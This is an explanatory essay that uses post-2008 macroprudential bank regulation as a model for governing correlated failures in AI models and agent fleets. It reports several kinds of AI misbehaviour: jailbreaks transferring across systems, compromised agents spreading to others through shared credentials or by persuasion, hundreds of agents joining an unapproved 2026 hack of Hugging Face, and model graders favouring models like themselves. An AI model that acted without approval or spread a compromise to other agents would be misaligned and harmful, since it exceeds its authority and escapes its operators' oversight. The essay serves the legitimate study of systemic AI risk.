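# Microprudential and Macroprudential Financial Regulation as a Model for AI Governance

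## Regulating each bank and regulating the banking system

Microprudential regulation aims to keep each bank or other financial firm solvent, judged on its own. Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the financial system as a whole working, so it also covers risks that no single firm sees or bears. The word "macroprudential" dates from the late 1970s but stayed rare until the 2007–08 financial crisis, when banks that had looked sound individually got into trouble at the same time. Regulators have since developed macroprudential tools, including extra capital requirements for the largest banks and capital requirements that rise during booms.

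Some writers argue that AI governance is still where bank regulation was before that crisis, and that it needs its own versions of the macroprudential tools. AI companies and government institutes test models one at a time, but more and more products and public services run on the same few models. A fault in one model could affect all the products and services that rely on it at once. In finance, most macroprudential tools act on a bank's capital.

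### Capital, leverage and risk weights

A bank borrows from depositors and other lenders and uses the money to make loans. Its assets are what it owns, mainly these loans, along with cash and government bonds. Its liabilities are what it owes. Capital is the difference between the two. It is the part of the bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Capital is a source of funds, which the bank has lent out or invested like the rest. People in banking speak of "holding" capital, which makes it sound like money set aside. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, calls this usage misleading.

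A hypothetical bank has £100 million of assets, funded by £94 million of borrowing and £6 million from its owners. Then £4 million of its business loans go bad, and it recovers none of the money.

| £ million | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds (risk weight 0%) | 20 | 20 |
| Mortgages (risk weight 50%) | 50 | 50 |
| Business loans (risk weight 100%) | 30 | 26 |
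| Total assets | 100 | 96 |
| Deposits and other borrowing | 94 | 94 |
| Capital | 6 | 2 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 55 | 51 |
| Capital as a share of total assets | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 10.9% | 3.9% |

The whole loss falls on capital, since the bank still owes its depositors and lenders £94 million. At the start, its assets were almost 17 times its capital, a multiple known as its leverage. This leverage is why modest losses can make a bank fail. A 6 per cent fall in the value of its assets wipes out the owners' capital, and a larger fall leaves the bank insolvent, with debts larger than its assets. Regulators usually use the inverse, the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets.

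A leverage ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a loan of the same size to a struggling restaurant chain. To account for the difference in risk, regulators use risk-weighted assets. They multiply each asset by a weight for its riskiness, add up the results and base required capital on the total. The weights in the table are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. Under the standardised approach in the rules that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes, banks take the weights from a common schedule.

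The weights can be wrong, though, and a bank that bought only assets with a weight of zero would need no capital, however much it borrowed. Many regulators therefore apply both measures. As the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) explains, the leverage requirement protects against errors in measuring risk, and it may be most useful where lending is complex and opaque.

Kress and Zhang (2024), in *The Macroprudential Myth*, put the pre-crisis requirement for the strictest kind of capital, mainly shares and retained profits, at an implicit 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Later rules set a minimum of 4.5 per cent plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent, for a total of 7 per cent. In July 2026 the UK's minimum leverage ratio was 3.25 per cent. After its loss the invented bank can still pay everyone it owes, but it falls below both the 7 per cent total and the minimum leverage ratio.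 To get back to 7 per cent of risk-weighted assets, it could raise about £1.6 million from shareholders or, if it found buyers at full price, sell about £22 million of business loans for cash.

Banks can cover the losses they expect by charging interest. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default can break even by charging a little over 5 per cent. Capital is for losses beyond those, which come in bad years, when many borrowers tend to default together. A bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash if enough depositors leave at once, because depositors can take their money out at any time while mortgages run for decades. Banks guard against that by holding assets they can sell quickly and by borrowing from lenders who cannot withdraw their money at short notice.

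Banks would probably choose to hold less capital than regulators require. Because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, depositors and investors have little reason to watch what a bank does with their money. The bank can then borrow cheaply and take larger risks at the taxpayer's expense. Capital requirements shift some of that cost back to the bank's owners. They do not prevent all failures, and British supervisors say openly that this is not their aim.

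### Two ways of looking at the same banks

The standard definitions come from Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the BIS, the Basel institution that serves central banks, and Claudio Borio, also at the BIS, who worked out the distinction at greater length. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech to bank supervisors, Crockett (2000) defined the microprudential aim as limiting the likelihood that individual institutions fail, and argued that the best justification for it is protecting depositors. He defined the macroprudential aim as limiting the costs of financial distress to the economy. He cited International Monetary Fund estimates that banking crises had directly cost more than 10 per cent of GDP in over a dozen cases in 15 years. Even depositors who recovered all their money bore some of these costs as taxpayers and workers.

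Crockett compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities, with each bank as one security. A microprudential regulator gives equal and separate weight to each security, while a macroprudential regulator cares how the whole portfolio performs. Suppose there are ten equal banks, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in any year. If they fail for unrelated reasons, five or more will fail in the same year about once in 40 million years. If all ten have made the same loans, they will all fail together about once a century. A regulator who assessed each bank separately would see no difference between the two systems. This is why Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, lists correlations and common exposures between institutions as "important" to the macroprudential view and "irrelevant" to the microprudential one. Firms have a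 common exposure when they depend on the same asset, supplier or model, so that one shock hits all of them.

A microprudential regulator works from the bottom up. It sets requirements by looking at the risks of each bank, and the safety of the system is whatever those standards add up to. A macroprudential regulator starts at the top. It decides how large a loss the system as a whole may risk, and sets each bank's requirement by how much that bank adds to the total. Two equally risky banks can face different requirements because the failure of one would do more damage. Crockett thought the total amount of capital could go up or down under the macroprudential approach, depending on how large the banks are and how far their exposures overlap.

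The two approaches differ most fundamentally in where they assume risk comes from. Microprudential regulation treats risk as coming from outside, so the only issue is whether each bank can withstand a shock such as a recession. Macroprudential regulation treats risk as partly the product of what firms do together. In Crockett's example, it is sensible for a single bank to lend less in a recession, but if all banks do so, the recession deepens and their existing loans become less likely to be repaid. Similarly, the invented bank above could repair its ratio by selling £22 million of loans at full price, but if every bank tried to sell in the same month, none could get full price.

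Crockett summarized the microprudential view as: "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". He objected that this standard may be too strict, since an occasional bank failure does little harm and a regulator who prevents every failure ends up protecting badly run banks from the market. It may also be insufficient, because banks can pursue their own soundness in ways that damage everyone else. Borio likewise argued that sound institutions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound system. The objection about sufficiency matters for AI, but it is weaker than it first sounds, because Borio claimed only that the value of individual soundness depends on how firms achieve it.

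Both men described the ends of a spectrum, and real supervisors fall somewhere between those ends. A rule's purpose and the theory of risk behind it determine which kind of rule it is, so a capital requirement can be microprudential or macroprudential depending on how the regulator sets it. People disagree about where actual rules fall. Kress and Zhang argue that most of what regulators have called macroprudential since 2008 is the older microprudential approach made bigger. They also repeat a comparison of microprudential regulation to medicine, which treats patients, and macroprudential regulation to public health, which protects populations.

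In a later paper, Borio divided the macroprudential task into a time dimension, which concerns how risk in the whole system builds up and recedes over the years, and a cross-sectional dimension, which concerns how risk is spread across the system. Crockett had already pointed out that measured risk tends to be lowest near the top of a boom, when, in hindsight, actual risk was greatest.

### Testing one model at a time

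AI has no close equivalent of capital requirements, but developers do routinely check models one at a time. Before a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) releases a new model, its staff and sometimes outside evaluators test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help with a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They also test whether its safeguards withstand attack. In published safety frameworks, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI promise stronger protections before they go further with a model that tests show has crossed a stated capability threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) classifies these tests and frameworks as microprudential because each deals with an individual model or release. Mehta's example of a problem they miss is a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak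 found in one company's system may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company can respond through its own review.

The label "microprudential" describes what these tests examine better than it describes their purpose. Microprudential rules mainly protect a bank's own depositors, while a test of whether a model will help with weapons is meant to protect people who may have no connection to the developer. Model-level testing therefore already has a public purpose that bank-by-bank supervision often lacked. But like microprudential regulation, it treats conditions outside the individual bank or model as fixed. A test of one model's abilities gives much the same result whether ten products or ten thousand will use the model, and whether or not competing models have the same weakness.

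### What "systemic" can mean for AI

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that many parts of a system fail together, so that a service the economy or society depends on breaks down. Writers on AI use the term more loosely, and the EU's AI Act has its own definition. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) try to clarify the term in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* by separating four levels at which such risk can arise.

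At the single-model level, the natural worry is about a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many products are built. Many users depend on the same model, so one fault affects them all. If a leading language model gives biased answers, the same bias enters hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

Multi-model risk arises when several models fail together, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. Trading firms with similar models might all sell at once. Multi-model risk also includes parallel failures among large numbers of agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, over many steps, with limited human review.

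Model-platform risk comes from building AI into a very large online service, where feedback can spread the harm. The paper's example is the chatbot Grok, which produced large numbers of intimate images of people without their consent on the social network X. Model-institution risk arises when public bodies or financial firms build AI into important decisions. For example, a police force that allocates its resources with a system trained on biased records will entrench the bias.

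The financial vocabulary suits single-model and multi-model risk well, since both are common exposures of the kind Borio described, but it suits the other two levels less well. The great harm in the Grok case did not depend on any other system failing, and biased policing can go on for years while every service keeps running. Hacker and colleagues count such cases as systemic because their test includes harm to groups and irreversible harm, as well as failures that cascade. That use of the word is defensible, but macroprudential tools exist to stop failures from coinciding or spreading, so there is little reason to expect much from them where neither happens.

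### AI in finance, and finance as a pattern for AI

Discussions of AI and financial regulation often mix two questions. The first is whether AI endangers the financial system. The second is whether financial regulation is a good model for governing AI, including AI that has nothing to do with banks.

Most official attention goes to the literal question of how AI affects the financial system. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings the country's financial regulators together, has been holding roundtables on AI. Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke at the May roundtable on cybersecurity and risk management (*Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, 2026). A month earlier, the Fed's then chair Jerome Powell and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called a meeting on how advanced models could affect banks' cybersecurity, according to *The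 AI Threat to Financial Stability* (Judge, 2026). In academic work, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes five ways AI could destabilise finance, from deliberate misuse to AI that evades the controls placed on it.

Answering one question does not settle the other. Existing financial regulators might be quite able to deal with a market crash caused by AI trading systems, but that would imply nothing about models that hospitals use. Macroprudential ideas could also help to govern AI in hospitals even if no bank used AI. The literal question still provides evidence for the analogy. One of the five dangers is an example of a common exposure, in which a few large AI vendors come to supply the whole industry, so that market participants form similar beliefs and act alike. Danielsson and Uthemann also give a reason for caution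 about copying macroprudential regulation. Microprudential supervisors have plenty of data, but macroprudential regulators have few crises to learn from. A typical OECD country is in a systemic crisis only one year in 43, and each crisis differs from the last in the details that regulators need.

Few people have developed the analogy at length. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), by the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, compares its proposed global oversight of AI with the work of bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research, applies the post-2008 banking rules to the models that frontier developers use internally. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, gives the most mathematical version. They mean their framework to cover agents that write software or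 sort patients as well as agents that trade, although the title is about finance.

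## How banks that were sound one by one made an unstable system

Borio's 2003 argument that sound institutions do not guarantee a sound system was theoretical. The financial crisis that began in 2007 provided evidence for it. *The Turner Review* (2009), published by Britain's bank supervisor at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), traces the crisis to American homeowners with weak credit records, who began to default on their mortgages in growing numbers in 2006 and 2007. By the autumn of 2007, banks on both sides of the Atlantic were struggling to borrow. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and within weeks governments were putting public money into major banks to keep them from collapsing. The first losses came from one part of one country's housing market, but they did so much damage because of how banks reacted to them and because so many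 banks had made the same bets.

### Fire sales

A fire sale is a forced sale at whatever price buyers will pay. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5. Its leverage is 20, the most its regulator or its lenders will accept. If its assets lose 1 in value, its capital drops to 4 and its leverage rises to almost 25. With capital of 4 the bank can have only 80 of assets, so the loss of 1 forces it to sell 19 of its remaining 99 and use the proceeds to repay debt.

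If every bank owns the same assets and sells them in the same week, their price falls. The last column below is based on an assumed fall of 2 per cent.

| | At the start | After the loss | One bank sells 19 at full price | Every bank sells 19 and the price falls 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 99 | 80 | 78.4 |
| Borrowing | 95 | 95 | 76 | 76.4 |
| Capital | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Leverage | 20 | 25 | 20 | 39 |

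Selling has raised each bank's leverage, and to get it back to 20 each would now have to sell almost half its remaining assets. The 2 per cent fall in prices is an invented figure, but a smaller fall could also cause a spiral. Any fall above about 0.8 per cent leaves the banks worse off than if none of them had sold, and a fall of a little over 4 per cent makes them all insolvent. Banks that sell nothing also take losses, because they have to value the assets they trade at current market prices.

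Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) were companies that banks set up off their balance sheets to borrow for short periods and buy long-term securities. To reassure lenders, many SIVs promised to wind themselves up if their assets fell below a set value. This was good protection for the lenders to any one SIV. But according to the FSA, falling prices in 2007 triggered these promises at many SIVs at once, they all tried to sell, and buyers disappeared.

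A bank can also shrink by making fewer new loans. Kress and Zhang cite an estimate that new bank lending to large borrowers fell by 79 per cent between mid-2007 and late 2008. Some of that fall must have happened because companies no longer wanted to borrow. The rest helped deepen the recession, much as Crockett had warned.

### Runs on short-term funding

The British mortgage lender Northern Rock failed in 2007 before anyone had found serious losses in its mortgages. It had grown quickly by borrowing from other financial firms and by selling bundles of its mortgages to investors. That summer it could no longer raise money either way, and ordinary depositors then started a run. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009) argues that Northern Rock might well have survived with the same assets if it had borrowed for longer periods.

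Northern Rock was an extreme case, but a system can be short of long-term funding even when no bank in it looks exposed. Brunnermeier and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Martin Hellwig. A saver puts money in a first bank and can withdraw it at any time. The first bank lends the money to a second for one week, the second lends it to a third for two weeks, and so on, until a 52nd bank lends it to a business for a year. A supervisor who examined any one of these banks would find a gap of about a week between the terms of its borrowing and its lending, too small to worry about. Together, though, the banks have funded a one-year loan with money that the saver can withdraw today. If the saver wants the money back, the first bank will not renew its loan to the second, which must find a new lender or default, and each bank down the chain can then face the same problem.

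Lenders can also run on a firm by demanding more collateral for the same loan. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm raises cash by handing over securities that it promises to buy back, often the next day. The lender advances less than the securities are worth, and the difference is the "haircut". The value of outstanding repos tripled between 2001 and 2007. International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures reproduced by the FSA show that the typical haircut on asset-backed securities, which are bundles of loans such as mortgages or car loans, rose from 3 to 5 per cent in April 2007 to 50 to 60 per cent in August 2008. A firm with $100 of these securities could borrow about $96 against them in April 2007 but only about $45 in August 2008. It had to find the other $51 elsewhere or sell securities. Each lender raised its haircut to protect its own money, but together the lenders forced fire sales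 that made the securities riskier to lend against.

Runs also spread from one firm to others that resemble it. After Lehman's bankruptcy, creditors pulled back from Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. None of the three was among Lehman's 30 largest unsecured creditors, and Kress and Zhang conclude that creditors fled because the firms looked like Lehman. In most industries, such as carmaking, a failed firm's rivals pick up its customers. A bank's failure instead makes people doubt similar banks, unless the cause is clearly specific to that bank, as when a single trader's hidden losses brought down Barings in 1995.

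### Losses passed between counterparties

Banks lend to and trade with each other far more than steel mills or hotels do, so one firm's failure can cause losses at others. The standard example is the American insurer AIG. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which it promised to pay other firms if mortgage assets lost value. Some of the contracts required AIG to hand over more collateral if its own credit rating fell. When the rating fell in September 2008, the demands for collateral drained AIG's cash, which made it look even less creditworthy.

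AIG then owed $10 billion to just six firms, including Goldman Sachs and UBS. Officials feared that these firms would fail if AIG did, and the US government arranged a rescue that eventually exceeded $182 billion. Because of the rescue, nobody knows whether the firms would have failed. Direct losses from a bank failure can be modest. Continental Illinois, an American bank that failed in 1984, eventually repaid more than 90 cents on the dollar to the banks that had lent to it. Brunnermeier and colleagues think Continental's sudden collapse could still have set off runs, because in the first days no one knows who will lose how much, and creditors withdraw their money from any bank that might have taken losses.

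### Common exposure to mortgages

Banks had been bundling mortgages into securities and selling them for decades. In theory this made banks safer, since investors all over the world would share the losses when borrowers defaulted. In April 2006 the IMF reported that the wider spread of credit risk had made the financial system more resilient. But banks had been buying the securities from one another, and the FSA later found that the vast majority of the losses had ended up on the books of banks and similar firms with high leverage.

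Many of these securities had the top credit rating, AAA, so banks needed little capital to hold them. That is reasonable for a single bank, since an AAA security is less likely to default than one rated BBB. But Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that AAA assets, many of them built from mortgages, lose value only when the whole system is in trouble, while a BBB loan often defaults for reasons specific to that loan. A bank holding AAA assets is generally a greater danger to the system than one holding BBB loans, if both have the same margin of capital above their requirements and their assets are equally likely to be downgraded.

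The banks' own risk models had a similar flaw, because they assumed that a bank's selling would not move the market and that other firms would not all sell at the same time. The models used recent price movements to estimate how much a bank might lose on its trades, and in the spring of 2007 they showed low risk.

### Diversification

Banks can make themselves safer by spreading their money over different kinds of assets. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that this makes each bank less likely to fail but makes systemic crises more likely.

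In a simple example, two banks each invest 100 and can each bear a loss of 7. They can choose between two assets whose losses are independent. In any year, each asset has an 8 per cent chance of losing 8 per 100 invested and a 2 per cent chance of losing 20. If each bank puts everything into a different asset, either loss is more than it can bear, so each bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Both fail only if both assets lose money in the same year, which has a 1 per cent chance (10 per cent times 10 per cent).

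Now suppose both banks split their money equally between the two assets. If one asset loses 8 and the other loses nothing, each bank loses 4 and survives. The banks fail if either asset loses 20, which costs each bank at least 10 and has a probability of 3.96 per cent, or if both assets lose 8, which has a probability of 0.64 per cent. The total probability of failure is 4.6 per cent. Because the banks now hold the same assets, they always fail together.

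| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

A supervisor who checked each bank separately would approve of the diversification, since it more than halves each bank's risk of failure. But while it removes an 18 per cent chance that one bank fails alone, it adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance that both fail. Everyone else is worse off if a joint failure does more than five times as much damage as a single one.

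A threshold of five times is not high. When one bank fails, the other can take over its customers and buy its assets, but when both fail nobody is left to do so. In IMF figures from 2008, recessions that followed banking trouble cost an average of about 20 per cent of GDP in lost output, against about 5 per cent for recessions that did not follow a financial crisis. The example is extreme because the diversified banks are identical, while real banks overlap only in part. But the trade-off could arise wherever many firms make the same sensible choice, including using the most reliable AI model.

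### What the inquiries concluded

Brunnermeier and colleagues blamed the crisis on the assumption, which Crockett had questioned in 2000, that a financial system is sound if each of its banks is sound. They called this a "fallacy of composition". Highly regulated banks in regulated countries had been at the center of the crisis, so they rejected the popular view that it came from too little regulation and that existing rules should simply cover more firms and countries. They still considered bank-by-bank rules necessary, but not sufficient.

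The FSA reached much the same conclusion about supervision in Britain and elsewhere, including its own. Supervisors had paid too little attention to systemic risk and to whether banks' whole business models could last, and they had not designed tools to deal with systemic risks as they emerged. Yet the first reform on the FSA's list was more and better capital for banks, a plainly microprudential remedy.

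### Were the banks just short of capital?

That recommendation suggests a simpler account of the crisis, in which banks had far too little capital and better microprudential rules might have been enough. The FSA's own evidence gives this account a lot of support. The pre-crisis minimum of 2 per cent for the strictest kind of capital was an international compromise from the 1980s with no theory behind it. The rules for assets that banks held for trading were laxer still. In 2007, four banks that the FSA uses as examples had to hold capital worth between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of these assets. At the bank with the lowest figure, the assets made up 57 per cent of everything it owned, so it is hard to call that bank sound even on its own.

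More capital would also have weakened most of the mechanisms above. A bank with capital of 10 and a leverage limit of 20 can lose 1 without having to sell anything. If the two diversified banks could each bear a loss of 11 instead of 7, their chance of failing together would drop from 4.6 per cent to 0.36 per cent. That is lower than the 1 per cent for the thinly capitalised banks that held different assets, so in this example extra capital reduces the risk of joint failure more than variety does.

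The objection is probably right about how bad the crisis was, but it is a weaker defence of assessing banks separately. A supervisor who did so in early 2007 had little reason to demand more, because almost all the big international banks were well above the minimum and their risk models looked reassuring. The FSA gave a macroprudential reason for higher requirements, which was the enormous cost to the economy when the banking system fails.

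If a bank must never fall below a minimum capital ratio, it cannot use the required capital to absorb losses and stay in business. In a crisis it will sell assets to protect its ratio, however high the minimum is. Some of the worst trouble was also outside the banks' capital requirements. AIG was an insurer, and the SIVs were off the banks' balance sheets. Brunnermeier and colleagues warned that raising capital requirements permanently, in bad times as well as good, would push more business towards firms that the rules did not reach.

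## How AI systems that pass their own tests can fail together

Two mechanisms from the financial crisis can also make AI agents fail together, even though agents have no capital or depositors and so cannot fail exactly as banks did. Firms that depend on the same thing can fail at the same time, as banks full of mortgage securities did, and one firm's failure can spread to other firms linked to it. Nagaraj and Lee model each mechanism mathematically for what they call a fleet, a large group of agents such as a company's several hundred coding assistants, in which every agent may have passed every test on its own.

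### A fault that all the agents share

In the first model, each agent loses J + ξ, where ξ is an ordinary loss independent of what happens to other agents. J is the loss from a common shock, an event that hits every agent at once, such as a bad update to the foundation model they all run on. J equals M if the shock happens, which has probability p, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a shock has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year and causes each agent a loss of 100, while ordinary losses average 1 per agent per year. Each agent's expected annual loss is then 2 (1 per cent of 100, plus 1). Nagaraj and Lee are more interested in expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5 per cent of years. In a large fleet, ordinary losses average out to about 1 per agent every year. The shock happens in 1 year in 100, so it occurs in one-fifth of the worst 5 per cent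 of years. Expected shortfall is therefore one-fifth of 100, plus 1, or 21 per agent, regardless of how many agents the fleet has.

Their Theorem 2.4 gives the general formula. As the fleet grows, expected shortfall per agent approaches Mp/(1 − τ) + μ, where μ is the average ordinary loss and 1 − τ is the share of years that count as the worst. The formula holds if the shock is no more common than those worst years.

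The table below compares independent faults with a shared one. In the middle column, each agent has a separate 1 per cent chance of losing 100. In the right-hand column, a single event makes every agent lose 100. The ordinary loss is fixed at 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Number of agents | Expected shortfall per agent, separate faults | Expected shortfall per agent, common shock |
|---|---|---|
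| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 21 |

A tester who examined one agent would get the same result in both columns, like the regulator who assessed ten banks one at a time. The mathematics also comes from banking, where it describes losses on large loan portfolios.

Expected shortfall is a crude measure of the value of variety, though. Suppose the company divides its agents equally among five models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a shock. The average loss per agent in a shock would fall from 100 to 20, but shocks would be about five times as common, so expected shortfall would still be 21. As with the diversified banks, variety helps only if a joint failure is disproportionately bad, which here means more than five times as bad as a failure of one-fifth of the fleet. That may well be true of hospitals, which can send patients to each other when only a few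 are in trouble.

Theorem 2.4 works out what follows if there is a common shock, but it does not show that one exists. If the probability of a shock, p, is zero, expected shortfall falls to 1 and the fleet has no systemic risk of this kind. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. All their numbers are illustrative, and they think the probability of a shock is the hardest quantity to estimate, because a fleet's whole history may contain one such event or none.

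### A fault that spreads from agent to agent

The second model starts with one compromised agent. Agents often share passwords, tools and files, and an attacker who controls one agent may be able to reach others through these links. The rate of spread depends on the average number of links per agent multiplied by the probability that a given link passes the compromise on. If each agent has ten links and each link has a 20 per cent chance of passing it on, the product is 2, so in the early stages each compromised agent compromises two more on average.

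By Theorem 2.7, the outcome changes abruptly when this product, β, passes 1. An outbreak dies out if β is below 1, but above that it can spread to a fixed share of the fleet, however large the fleet is. That share, S, solves S = 1 − e^(−βS), because an agent escapes only if none of its links brings the problem from an affected agent. On average βS links would do so, and the chance that none does is e^(−βS).

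| Links per agent × chance of transmission | How far an outbreak can spread in a very large fleet |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | About five agents on average |
| 1.2 | 31% of the fleet |
| 1.6 | 64% of the fleet |
| 2.0 | 80% of the fleet |

Near the threshold, a few extra shared passwords can turn a local problem into an outbreak that reaches a third of the fleet, and no test of a single agent would detect the difference. Chance also matters, since even at a product of 2, about one starting point in five doesn't lead to a large outbreak.

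A company can limit the spread by dividing its fleet into segments with no links between them. With four equal segments and a product of 2, an outbreak that would have reached 80 per cent of the fleet can reach only 20 per cent, because it reaches 80 per cent of one segment and cannot spread to the others. This assumes that agents keep the same number of links inside their smaller segment. If the company cut the links between segments without adding new ones, each agent would keep about a quarter of its links, the product would drop to 0.5 and the outbreak would die out.

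The 20 per cent cap applies to each starting point, so an attacker who gets into all four segments can still reach 80 per cent of the fleet. The cap can also fail if agents in different segments can message each other, because a compromised agent may persuade another to do something harmful without breaking into it. In a later theorem, Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the technical one. A fleet with a technical product of 0.8 looks safe, but if persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31 per cent of the agents. If persuasion alone has a product above 1, dividing up the technical links puts no limit on the outbreak.

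These results are for a random network in which no agent is much better connected than the rest. Real fleets probably have hubs, such as a shared code repository. Nagaraj and Lee expect other networks to have a threshold too, but not always at 1.

Using different foundation models should also slow the spread, because an attack written for one model may fail on another. This helps less when the models are similar.

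### Harm from a single model

Both theorems are about large numbers of agents, but a single AI model might do enormous harm without being part of a network. If a model gave one group of terrorists workable instructions for making a pandemic virus, it would hardly matter how many other people used the model or whether its competitors had the same flaw. It is therefore right to test individual models for abilities like this.

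The EU's AI Act judges systemic risk largely by what a single model can do. It ties the term to "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this approach could miss smaller systems built deep into critical infrastructure, while covering large models that few people depend on.

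These views are compatible because they concern different dangers. A test for dangerous abilities could identify a model that helps terrorists, but it would not detect the risk from a mediocre model that half a country's hospitals used to decide which patients to see first.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Copies of one model will mostly share its faults. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part in the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that few refused, even though no operator had approved their actions. It is less obvious whether models from competing companies fail together. If they do, a common shock could hit people who thought they had spread their risk by using models from several companies.

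*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models guessing at random among them would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on 42 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, against 13 per cent expected by chance.

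Having the same developer explained only a little of this agreement, raising it by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Having the same architecture raised it by about 8. Models that shared neither still agreed roughly 40 per cent of the time. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

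They also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have been turned down by all 20 firms. With the language models, about 20 per cent were. Some of those people were presumably a bad match for the job, so not all of the gap is error, but it does show that applicants get little protection from employers using different models.

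More accurate models had more similar errors in this study. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it rises towards 1 as the models' answers become more alike. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions they used.

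Developers increasingly use one model to check another, but a checker that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will let them pass. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of other models, and the markers favoured models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71 per cent of a small Alibaba model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Meta model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Meta model had scored 51 per cent and the small Alibaba model 41.

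However, as models become more accurate, the number of questions they all get wrong can fall even while their errors become more alike. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models would get far more of the questions right.

### Hard questions or similar models?

Models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 75 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 6 per cent of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95 per cent of the easy ones and 55 per cent of the hard ones right. Both models will then be wrong on about 10 per cent of all questions, even if they have nothing else in common.

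*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for question difficulty, and much of the apparent similarity disappeared. On HELM, some pairs of models went from strongly similar to slightly less similar than expected by chance. Nikhil Garg also worked on the earlier paper by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly correcting his own result.

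The correction has a weakness, which the paper also demonstrates. The method estimates how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong, so a blind spot shared by all the models will look like a set of hard questions. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's models alone, those models looked unrelated to one another, which is hard to believe. Their similarity reappeared as models from other companies were added. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of developers, some similarity remained after the correction, and it corresponded to who had made the models and what they had built them from. Jo and colleagues conclude that some shared error on the leaderboard is real, but that the HELM data are inconclusive.

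If every available model misreads the same rare kind of scan, it may not matter to the patients harmed whether the models are too alike or the scan is too hard. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If one family of models shares a blind spot, a hospital can protect itself by also using a model from another family. But a second model does not help if the scan is too hard for all of them, and the hospital would do better to ask a radiologist.

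Some of the highest correlations in this literature also overstate how similar the models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Part of that correlation would appear among any sensible forecasters, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 practical calculations and found lower correlations, of 0.38 to 0.65, in which problems they got right.

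### How much a second model helps

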